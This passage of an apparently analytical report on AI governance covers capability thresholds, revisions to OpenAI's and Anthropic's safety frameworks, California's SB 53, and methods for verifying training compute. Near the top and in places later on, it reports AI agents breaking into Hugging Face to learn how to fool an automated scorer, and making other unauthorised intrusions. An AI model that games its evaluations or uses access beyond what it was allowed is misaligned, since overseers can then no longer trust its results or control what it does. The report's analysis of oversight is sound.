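Even the cause of an incident can be uncertain. OpenAI's report describes agents searching online for solutions to the test. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents could already produce answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the automatic scorer. Anthropic at first described its intrusions as closer to operational failures, but weeks later attributed them partly to the models' reckless behaviour and biased reasoning. A database that recorded only the companies' first explanations would have got some of the causes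 wrong.

### What a proper test would need

Developers would have to publish specific forecasts before events, for example the probability that a model will gain unauthorised access to an outside system within six months under stated conditions. Researchers could then score each forecast:

error = (forecast probability − outcome)<sup>2</sup>

A forecast can be scored by its squared error, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 2% has an error of 0.96 if the event happens and 0.0004 if it doesn't. One result is weak evidence, but the average error over many forecasts would show whether capability ratings predict events better than a simple guess based on past rates. OpenAI warned before the breach that benchmark thresholds "cannot capture every way a model may be used", but it gave no probabilities.

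Researchers also need to know how many opportunities there were for an incident. Six of the seven runs in Anthropic's four incidents came from the first 141,000 transcripts, a rate of about one in 23,500. Dividing all seven by the 481 million transcripts in the wider search gives about one in 69 million. The first rate is more relevant to cyber tests with possible internet access, while the second includes many transcripts of work in which an intrusion was hardly possible.

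Existing misuse reports have this problem too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents cases from operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks and biological misuse. These cases help with building scenarios, but they can't show how much misuse Anthropic failed to detect.

A better record would include near misses, attempts that safeguards blocked, and runs in which nothing went wrong. For each run, it would list the model version, instructions, token budget, tools, internet access and active safeguards. Researchers could then compare models above and below a threshold under the same conditions, and separately estimate how much the safeguards prevented.

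Too few new models come out each year to test the metrics on major disasters, but researchers have plenty of runs for studying smaller failures. They would need about 770 independent runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 1% and 3%. They would still have to argue that the small failures are relevant to catastrophic ones.

Reporting rules limited to severe harm would not supply this data. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a US bill called the AI Kill Switch Act would require reports of events such as ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage or a loss of control, but only if they happen outside structured testing. That exception would exclude the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's four intrusions.

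Outside investigators would also need access to training records. The Decoder reports that METR wants to search training data for similar behaviour and to have developers retrain models without parts of that data to see whether the behaviour changes. Anthropic's agreement with METR is a partial step towards this, giving METR access to transcripts from outside the incident period and to employees who may share confidential information.

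## How do companies and lawmakers shape the metrics?

The companies that investigated their own incidents in 2026 had also decided which thresholds applied to the models involved. A developer words the capability threshold, picks and runs the tests, judges the results, and pays for the extra safeguards if it decides a model has crossed the threshold. Aircraft makers, by comparison, must meet limits that a regulator sets.

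### One company in every role

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject that advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. At Anthropic, an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to develop or release models and interprets its safety policy in unclear cases. The officer and the chief executive propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors. Anthropic promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice.

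Anthropic is subject to some checks. Staff can report suspected violations anonymously, and the board receives quarterly updates on those reports. About once a year, a third party reviews whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

The people who run the tests also depend on the company for their jobs. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Either way, OpenAI decides how many people look for dangerous capabilities in its models.

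Crossing a threshold can be expensive. After the Hugging Face breach and the first warning about Astra, OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A simple calculation shows how such costs could influence a borderline decision. Suppose extra safeguards cost $50 million and would prevent $1 billion of harm if the model is in fact dangerous. For society, they are worth the money if the chance of danger is above:

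$50 million ÷ $1 billion = 5%

If the company would bear only a tenth of the harm itself, through lawsuits and lost customers, the safeguards pay off for the company only above:

$50 million ÷ $100 million = 50%

A company that followed only its financial interest would therefore skip the safeguards for a model with a 30% chance of being dangerous. Companies also have other motives, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have added safeguards when they had not confirmed a danger but could not rule it out. But most thresholds are vague enough that a company could defend either adding safeguards or skipping them.

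### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic publishes a changelog with its Responsible Scaling Policy, so outsiders can follow the revisions and the reasons for them. The table lists the main recorded changes. The last column is a judgment about whether each one made the policy easier or harder to meet.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full tests at least every six months instead of every three | Frequent deadlines left too little time for thorough testing | Looser |
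| October 2024 | Signs of autonomous replication lead to more testing, not automatically to stronger safeguards | Abilities at that level do not call for stronger safeguards | Looser |
| October 2024 | New threshold for AI research | Progress could outpace the company's ability to assess risks | Stricter |
| March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes | To clarify which abilities need more than the existing safeguards | Stricter |
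| May 2025 | Security standard covers fewer insiders | Theft by insiders adds little to the risks in question | Looser |
| February 2026 | Most demanding safeguards become recommendations for the industry; regular risk reports become compulsory | One company cannot contain the risk alone | Looser on safeguards, stricter on reporting |
| April 2026 | Trustees can request outside review of risk reports and approve the reviewers | None given | Stricter |
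| May 2026 | New wording for the upper biology threshold | A closer match to the feared scenario | Looser |
| July 2026 | AI progress must be twice as fast as two baselines instead of one | To detect the start of dramatic self-improvement | Looser |

Anthropic mostly added thresholds for abilities its models did not yet have, and relaxed rules that already applied or might soon apply. The exceptions concern disclosure, as the company has had to publish risk reports since February 2026 and its trustees have gained more say over who reviews them. On balance, Anthropic now promises less action than it did in 2023, but more reporting.

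#### Testing half as often

Anthropic doubled the interval between rounds of testing after finishing one round three days late, arguing that teams with more time would produce better tests. It also admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

That argument can be checked with a little arithmetic. If a dangerous ability can appear at any time, and each round of tests has a chance p of detecting it, the average delay before detection is:

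delay = interval ÷ 2 + interval × (1 − p) ÷ p

Suppose a hurried test detects the ability 60% of the time and a careful one 90%. Hurried tests every three months would take 3.5 months on average to detect it, and careful tests every six months would take 3.7, so switching to careful tests would add little delay. But if the hurried tests detected the ability 80% of the time, switching would raise the average delay from about 2.3 months to 3.7. Anthropic could show which case is closer to the truth by running hurried and careful versions of the same tests on one model and publishing the difference.

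#### Fewer insiders to guard against

In May 2025, Anthropic activated ASL-3, its safeguards for models that might help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. That month, it also narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 security must protect against. It had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but it now excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised.

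Anthropic reasoned that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, was more likely to cause this than theft, and that few employees would be able to steal the model. This argument about likelihood is reasonable, but one thief who put the model online would also give large numbers of people access without safeguards.

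The timing invites suspicion because Anthropic relaxed the standard just when the company had to meet it. Anthropic explained why it considered the insider threat small, but did not say whether its security could have met the older wording. If its security could have met that wording, the change made little practical difference to the company and the suspicion is mostly unfounded.

#### From promises to recommendations

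GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic, in its first policy, committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The May 2025 version still allowed Anthropic to deploy a model only if the model was far enough from the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place.

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its safety policy to separate what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. It gave three reasons in its announcement: capability levels had turned out to be ambiguous, governments had moved slowly, and a single company might be unable to meet the highest requirements. For example, RAND had judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic added that it could have defined the higher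 levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have gone against the policy's purpose.

Anthropic also argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may well be true, but Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, when it promised to pause. The main changes since then were that it had lost some hope of government action and its models had moved closer to the demanding levels. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had written that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the AI research threshold, and that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like".

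Anthropic still commits to delaying "highly capable" models, but only in certain circumstances. It defines such models by the AI research threshold. An appendix to the policy sets out how the commitment depends on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
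| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model has strong safety measures | Match or exceed those measures, with delays if necessary |
| A rival is close behind and has weak safety measures | No required delay, though Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause |

Anthropic therefore has no obligation to delay if even one rival is careless. Anthropic also judges whether the evidence about its rivals is clear enough, and it acknowledges that it will often not know enough to tell which situation applies.

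### OpenAI's competitor clause

In April 2025, OpenAI said it may adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025). It would have to confirm first that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective.

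The clause is based on marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to a baseline that includes rivals' models. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests, while those on an equally capable rival model block 40%. OpenAI could lower its rate to 50% and still be more protective than the rival. If every company had the same clause, they could all lower their safeguards to just above the level of the least careful company.

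Requiring OpenAI to acknowledge publicly that it has used the clause is a real protection, because outsiders would at least know. The condition about overall risk is weaker, because OpenAI makes that judgment itself while it is losing customers to a competitor with fewer restrictions.

OpenAI's clause lets it lower its safeguards when a rival is careless, while Anthropic's appendix requires it to raise its own when rivals are careful. This difference matters most if the leading companies are all careful, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has promised to keep strict safeguards if one of the others doesn't.

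### A level without a plan

In the same revision, OpenAI dropped the two lowest of its four risk levels and kept only High and Critical. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the framework now covered only dangers that someone could name and measure in advance. He also argued that the discarded levels had given people a scale for thinking about how dangerous different models were, even though nobody objected to releasing a Medium model. With only two levels, a model can become much more capable without any change in its rating.

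AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that OpenAI required safeguards during development once a model reached the Critical threshold, but had not yet worked out what those safeguards should be.

Astra brought that day closer in August 2026. OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework, most of which dated from 2023, now that models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI said the wider changes were part of a general tightening of standards, not simply a reaction to the breach. It wanted the new framework to cover training as well as deployment and to account for the environments in which models operate.

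The company changed its practice without waiting for the new text. It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and began to require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it also required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools.

That last rule is a different kind of threshold because it compares a new model with an existing one instead of describing an ability. Anthropic had made a similar comparison when it promised a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Evaluators can apply such a rule by giving both models the same tests. They don't have to decide what "significantly help" means, though they still have to choose the tests. But the comparison doesn't measure how dangerous the older model was. Sol's record at Hugging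 Face suggests that OpenAI could have set the threshold lower.

On 1 September, two weeks after announcing the rewrite of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI designated Astra Critical under the old threshold, although it could have changed the definition first. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement for the framework by early December.

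### Learning or retreat?

OpenAI and Anthropic both describe revision as learning. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* calls the framework a "living document", and Anthropic uses the same phrase for its policy. They have a good case, because nobody in 2023 knew which tests would saturate or how hard it would be to define faster AI progress, and companies need to be able to correct bad thresholds. Google's framework allows for some revision by letting the company move its alerts.

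On a sceptical reading, companies make demanding promises about distant models and soften them as those models arrive. A promise to pause does not restrict a company until the conditions for pausing are met, so its value depends on what the company does then. Anthropic's revisions of May 2025, February 2026 and May 2026 all fit this reading.

Timing alone is weak evidence, though, because flaws in a threshold also come to light when a model gets close to it. Anthropic discovered how loosely it had worded its upper biology threshold when its models began to meet the literal wording. Suppose 80% of revisions would come close to a crossing if companies were retreating, and 60% would if they were learning. Someone who began undecided and then saw one such revision should put the chance of retreat at:

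0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 57%

The AI research threshold provides better evidence, because Anthropic eventually reported crossing it. The July revision made the threshold harder to meet. Yet according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic disclosed on 10 November, in an amendment to its share-offering prospectus, that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, because the policy also covers a doubling of progress that the company expects but has not yet observed.

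The July change in wording may have delayed the finding that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, though it was a poor way to avoid crossing altogether. METR calculated from the unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed by 15 July, a week after the new wording took effect, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

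Anthropic disclosed the crossing in its prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so Anthropic had a reason to be frank there that was unrelated to its safety policy. In an earlier draft from October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened.

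By November, crossing the threshold also had milder consequences than it would have had under a strict promise to pause. Anthropic has to complete ambitious security projects, record all its critical development work, and search the records for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It recommends much more for the industry as a whole, including controls strong enough to stop even a malicious chief executive from using the company's models to cause a catastrophe, but it does not commit to meeting that standard unilaterally. A company can more easily admit crossing a threshold when doing so has few consequences. This makes its reports more trustworthy, but it also makes the threshold less effective at slowing development.

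Companies could give clearer evidence of why they change their thresholds. After a change, a developer could apply both the old and the new wording to its next few models and publish both results. If the results agreed, the revision would have had no effect on safeguards. If a model crossed only the old threshold, the company would have to defend the difference openly. The company could also publish changes several months before they take effect, ideally before it has test results for the models concerned. If a company revises its rules because it has learned something, it should sometimes tighten a rule that already binds it, even to its own disadvantage. OpenAI did this in August when it extended monitoring to more of its training, though only after its models had broken into another company.

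### Enforcing a company's own promises

Legal enforcement makes it harder for developers to ignore their frameworks, but it can also discourage them from making precise commitments. California's SB 53 holds large developers to their own published commitments. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper, objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the state attorney general's suspicions.

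The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Lawmakers had originally proposed $10 million, but reduced it in amendments that also exempted false statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, according to the California State Assembly. Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* (2026) accepts that the penalty gives the state some leverage, but argues that accountability would also require institutions that can investigate concerns and trace harm to particular decisions.

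Neither figure would do much to change the borderline decision described earlier, in which safeguards cost $50 million and the company bears $100 million of the potential harm. Suppose the state has a 20% chance of discovering that a company wrongly left a dangerous model below the threshold. A fine of $1 million then adds $0.2 million to the company's expected loss:

$50 million ÷ ($100 million + $0.2 million) ≈ 49.9%

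The fine lowers the level at which safeguards pay off from 50% to 49.9%. A $10 million fine would lower it to 49%, and it would take a $4.5 billion fine to reach society's 5%. The penalty is small compared with the cost of the safeguards, although a company could face several violations at once, and bad publicity probably deters large developers more than the fine does.

Even a small penalty can lead lawyers to draft vaguer commitments. If SB 53 had applied in 2024, Anthropic's three-day delay could have counted as a violation, because the company had promised tests every three months. A rival that promised to test "regularly" could have waited a year and argued that it had complied. A vague capability threshold offers similar protection. Anthropic publicly explained why it rejected the literal reading of its biology threshold, and a company that did the same could probably claim good faith.

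Companies appear to be separating their voluntary promises from their legal obligations. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices meet California and EU requirements. OpenAI keeps the Preparedness Framework for its overall approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also handles legal requirements in separate documents. Companies have legitimate reasons for this, since laws define catastrophic risk in their own ways. But if regulators can enforce only the legal document, a company has little reason to move its most demanding promises into that document.

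#### Rules that lawmakers copied from companies

The influence also runs from companies to lawmakers. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), American states have mostly passed modest bills that resemble existing industry practice, while the strictest proposals have failed. Anthropic wrote a model transparency framework specifically for legislators. CSIS was surprised that Anthropic's framework left out security measures such as protecting a model's weights, which every other framework in the comparison included.

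Outside audits show how much lawmakers disagree about checking companies' claims:

| Law or code | Who writes the framework | Outside audits or evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developer | Optional; lawmakers added a requirement in July 2025 and then removed it |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developer | Optional; lawmakers removed a requirement after fierce opposition |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Developer | Compulsory |
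| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developer | The Act itself does not make them compulsory |

Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (October 2025), published before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, found that California's law set lower penalties than New York's bill but gave California's technology department broader regulatory authority. New York later moved closer to California's approach.

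The European code covers more dangers than the American laws, including large-scale manipulation and violations of people's rights, so developers have less freedom to leave out an inconvenient category. The American laws also limit that freedom, though to a lesser extent. All of them cover cyberattacks, which Anthropic dropped from the thresholds in its voluntary policy. But under all these rules, developers still choose most of the details, including where a dangerous level of capability begins, so they still have an incentive to set a vague or high threshold.

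#### How much detail?

In *Trust but Verify*, a study of how to implement SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues identify the level of detail in frameworks as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. They see the law mainly as a way to generate evidence. Companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies verify the claims.

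If evidence is the aim, the state should want commitments that produce information even when a company falls short. Three ways of promising to test a model show the difference:

| Commitment | Tests are three days late | Tests are a year late |
|---|---|---|
| "We test regularly" | No violation, and nobody outside finds out | Arguable, and perhaps nobody finds out |
| "We test every three months" | Violation | Violation |
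| "We test every three months, or publish the reason for a delay within a week" | No violation if the company explains | No violation if the company explains, but the public knows |

The last version is more precise than the first and less risky for the company than the second. A regulator could ask for capability thresholds in the same form. The developer would name its tests, the score that would cause concern and the number of attempts, and would have to explain publicly if it later reached a different conclusion than those scores suggested. It could still replace a saturated test, but would have to do so publicly.

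This would not stop a developer from choosing an easy test or a high pass mark. Someone else would have to set or approve the threshold. The experts who could do so are scarce and often move between developers and the bodies that might oversee them. Since finishing their work on *Trust but Verify*, one member of its writing group has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

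California may take over more of this work. On 18 November 2026, the state announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If the state wrote the standards, developers could no longer choose their own pass marks. The standards would also have to change as tests saturate, and a legislature or agency usually takes longer than a company to rewrite a rule.

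## How can outsiders check a compute declaration?

Regulators still have to rely on developers' own figures to enforce compute limits because there is no established technical way to check a training run, according to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang). An outsider would need to establish that the developer did the computing it declared and that it did no other computing it should have declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate problems. Records can show that the declared computing took place, but ruling out undeclared computing is harder because a developer that wants to stay under a limit won't hand over records of it.

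### Estimates from chips, power and spending

Large-scale computing needs chips, electricity and money, and outsiders can estimate all three. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates OpenAI's computing capacity from the company's disclosure that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI used the specifications of Nvidia's chips and an assumed mix of chip models to convert this to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a common unit.

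Cloud spending gives a second estimate:

average number of chips = yearly spending ÷ (price per chip-hour × 8,760 hours)

OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, that would pay for about 910,000 H100s running all year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 400,000 to 1.7 million H100s during the year, which averages about 900,000 if it grew at a constant percentage rate. The two figures match so closely partly by luck, since at $3 per hour the same spending would pay for only 610,000 chips.

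The two methods agree less well for Anthropic. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's power capacity at around 70% of OpenAI's, but its cloud bill was reportedly just over 40% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or the memo may be unreliable because a competitor wrote it. Google's compute is even harder to estimate because Google divides its chips between its AI lab, cloud customers and other services without publishing the full breakdown. Chip sales give only a loose upper limit on how many chips are running. Of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025, Epoch AI thinks 12 to 16 million were in operation.

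Epoch AI calls these figures more tentative than its usual data. It has since turned them into a regular series covering five developers, described in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

All of these estimates cover whole companies. To check the training compute of one model, an outsider also needs to know how many chips trained it and for how long. If OpenAI had used all 1.7 million H100-equivalents for 90 days at 40% utilisation, it could have performed about 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, about 50 times the American legal limit. An outsider can therefore use capacity figures to show that a company could have exceeded the limit, but not to tell whether a particular model did.

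A published architecture narrows the range of plausible compute figures. If a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can count the parameters. The usual formula needs only one other number, the quantity of training text, and outsiders mostly have to rely on the developer for it.

Epoch AI grades its confidence in each training compute estimate and now defines the grades by 90% confidence intervals, according to its *Changelog*. Its estimates from benchmark scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If a developer declared 0.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and Epoch AI estimated 1.8 × 10<sup>26</sup>, the twofold gap would not be evidence of misreporting, even though the figures are on opposite sides of the American limit. A tenfold gap would be worth investigating.

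Cloud providers have much better information than other outsiders. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which therefore have their own records of how many chips each developer used and when. A regulator with the power to demand those records could independently check a developer's total chip-hours, but would still need to find out what the chips were doing.

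### Re-running part of a training run

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check a compute declaration after training. At random moments, software built into each AI chip would store a *hash* of the part of the model's weights held on that chip. A hash is a short code that would almost certainly be different if the weights were different. The developer would keep a "training transcript" containing the data, the settings and a series of saved states of the model. If an inspector later found a hash on a chip, the developer would have to provide the transcript of the training run that the hashed weights came from.

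The inspector would then check that the transcript was genuine by repeating small parts of the training. Starting from one saved state, the inspector would train the model on the recorded data and compare the result with the next saved state. The two should be almost identical, with slight differences caused by small variations in how chips calculate. A genuine transcript shows how much compute and what data the run used. To protect trade secrets, both sides would do this on isolated chips that they both trust, and the inspector would never see the raw data.

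Inspectors wouldn't have to visit every chip:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share of chips involved × chance that a chip holds evidence)<sup>inspections</sup>

Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100s and spends a year on a training run of about 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The run would occupy at least 4% of the chips. If each chip saves its weights every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of holding a copy from the past month. With 60 random inspections over the year, the chance of finding evidence is:

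1 − (1 − 0.04 × 0.95)<sup>60</sup> ≈ 90%

Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could watch for runs of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP anywhere in the world, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The estimate assumed a world stock of chips equivalent to 30 million H100s. If the stock triples in 2026, as Epoch AI thought likely, it will reach about 60 million, and the same method would need about 460 inspectors for runs of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP or about 46 for runs of 10<sup>26</sup>.

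Making transcripts hard to fake is still unsolved. Shavit built on proof-of-learning, an earlier method that other researchers had already fooled, and left a secure version as an open problem. Many chips already in use also lack the necessary security features.

*SciCheck* (2026) develops the idea of re-running samples. The trainer divides the training run into segments and records the model's state at the start and end of each. After each pass through the data, the trainer publishes a code that commits them to those records. A random draw then decides which segments the verifier will repeat, so the trainer can't prepare the right ones in advance. If the trainer had faked 5% of the segments, 50 random checks would have a 92% chance of including at least one of them. The trainer can delete the records for segments that weren't drawn, which saves a lot of storage.

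A verifier can confirm that the declared training took place by repeating segments of it, but this won't reveal a second training run on chips the verifier doesn't know about.

### Accounting for every chip

*Compute accounting* is meant to rule out hidden runs. As *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains it, a developer would verify everything its data centres did and show that the total matches their capacity:

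unexplained compute = capacity − verified work − verified idle time

Suppose a data centre can perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations a month. If its owner can verify 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations of work and another 10<sup>25</sup> of idle capacity, the remaining 10<sup>25</sup> would be enough to train a model up to the European limit.

A declaration that follows the counting rules can also fall well short of the computation the chips performed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a developer that declares 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for a run in which its chips performed 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The difference comes from repeated calculations that the European rules let providers leave out. Re-running a sample of the training with the developer's code would show how much of the gap comes from these repeated calculations.

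Capacity is only an upper limit, so a verifier also needs evidence of how hard the chips worked. A power meter outside the chip is attractive because the developer's software can't alter its readings. The difficulty is that the energy used per operation varies:

energy = operations × energy per operation + overhead

The same amount of electricity can therefore power many low-energy operations or fewer high-energy ones. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this variation on Nvidia's A100 chips. In the worst case, a verifier with only power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of everything the machine could have done in the declared number format. The figure fell to 5.9% if the verifier could also re-run the declared work and impose other restrictions. The data centre in the example could still hide a run larger than the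 European limit within two months.

#### What researchers have tried

The type of work may be easier to detect than the amount. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A statistical model was trained on current from the permitted work to flag anything else. It caught at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in several ways. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

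This is a strong result for a first test, but Kimpson used only one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, and did not test an operator who adapts to the detector. The method also depends on trustworthy recordings of the permitted work. If the operator tampers with them, the detector can miss training without any sign that something is wrong. False alarms could also be a problem. The rate is uncertain because it comes from a single alarm, but one every 8.8 hours per chip would mean about 11,000 an hour in a data centre with 100,000 monitored chips.

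Earlier detectors, which learned from examples of forbidden training, identified the type of work with 97–98% accuracy. Kimpson reports that their detection rate fell as low as 43% against some disguises that were not in those examples.

Tests on whole data centres are less advanced. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) used simulated power readings because its researchers had no real ones.

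Baker and colleagues propose combining six kinds of evidence, so that a developer would have to defeat all of them to hide a violation. The three technical kinds are security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. Developers could probably evade these until researchers made substantial progress. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. They need little or no new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and whether they keep quiet.

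In June 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rated the feasibility of compute accounting as medium and estimated that it was less than a year away. Eighteen months later, the technical tools were still not ready to deploy, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert who writes as David (in Somerville). A treaty to pause training today would probably require shutting down data centres and using inspectors and satellites to check that they stayed off.

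### Auditing how a company divides its compute

An allocation figure needs the same two checks. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, writes that auditors must verify that the company divides the compute they can see as it claims, and that it has no other compute. Lifland argues that almost any plan to slow AI development depends on these checks, even one based on safeguards, because a company could switch the safeguards off on chips that nobody checks.

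Dean and Larsen, Lifland's colleagues at the AI Futures Project, set out a procedure in November 2026. The company would first log every workload, recording its chip-hours, chip type, time and who started it. For research, the log would also include the code and data. If an AI agent launched the job, the entry would point to that agent, so an auditor could trace a chain of automated jobs back to its origin. Some customers' agreements prevent the company from keeping transcripts. For these customers, the log would still show the model and the number of tokens, but an auditor would have less evidence of what the computing was for.

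The company then converts all its chip-hours to one unit, such as H100-equivalents. The conversion ratio it chooses can change the share of compute reported for each use. Suppose a company uses 100 chip-hours on new chips for research and 100 on old chips for serving customers. If a new chip counts as two old ones, research accounts for 67% of the compute, and if it counts as three, research accounts for 75%. Both ratios could be defensible, because a new chip may speed up some kinds of work more than others. Dean and Larsen therefore propose that companies publish their ratios.

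Next, people and AI systems classify each workload as capabilities or non-capabilities, using Dean and Larsen's broad definition of capabilities work. The company also estimates how much of its compute was idle, including spare chips and new equipment not yet in use. In Dean and Larsen's example, the result looks like this:

| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% |
| Serving customers, with the results also used in training | 2% |
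| Serving customers, other | 19% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |
| Non-capabilities research | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The first two rows together make up the 66% that they count as capabilities.

The company publishes these shares regularly, perhaps every two weeks, with its method and an estimated error rate. It also describes about 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random with probability proportional to the compute they used. A third-party auditor verifies the disclosure, which lists any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosure in the framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move it somewhere with greater liability, such as the company's financial disclosures. They expect that chief executives and boards would then check the figures much more carefully themselves.

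#### What 30 correct projects can prove

If outsiders sample projects in proportion to compute, a project that used 10% of the compute is ten times as likely to be picked as one that used 1%. The sample therefore helps estimate the share of compute that the company misclassified, which matters more than the share of projects misclassified.

If the true misclassified share is m, the chance of drawing 30 projects without finding a misclassified one is:

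(1 − m)<sup>30</sup>

If 9.5% of a developer's projects were misclassified, an auditor who checked 30 at random would have about a 5% chance of finding no mistakes. So even if the auditor finds none, the misclassified share could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. This assumes that the auditor recognises every misclassified project they check. If they recognise only half, the upper limit roughly doubles.

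| Projects checked, no mistakes found | Highest plausible share if the auditor spots every mistake | If the auditor spots half |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 19% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.0% |

Whether 30 is enough depends on how much compute the sample covers. In the example disclosure, non-capabilities research is 4% of the company's compute, so a tenth of it is 0.4% of the total. But if the sample covered 80%, a tenth would be 8% of the total, enough to conceal a large research programme.

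Regular disclosure also helps. A company that published every two weeks would describe about 780 projects a year, and if none were misclassified, the upper limit on the average misclassified share would fall to about 0.4%. That limit is too low if the same long projects keep coming up, because checking a project ten times provides little more evidence than checking it once. Sampling logged projects also cannot detect work that is missing from the log, however large the sample.

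#### The 6% estimate

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to evade it. The main risks are that a company uses computing outside its accounts or classifies capabilities work as something else. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies were under significant pressure to evade the procedure.

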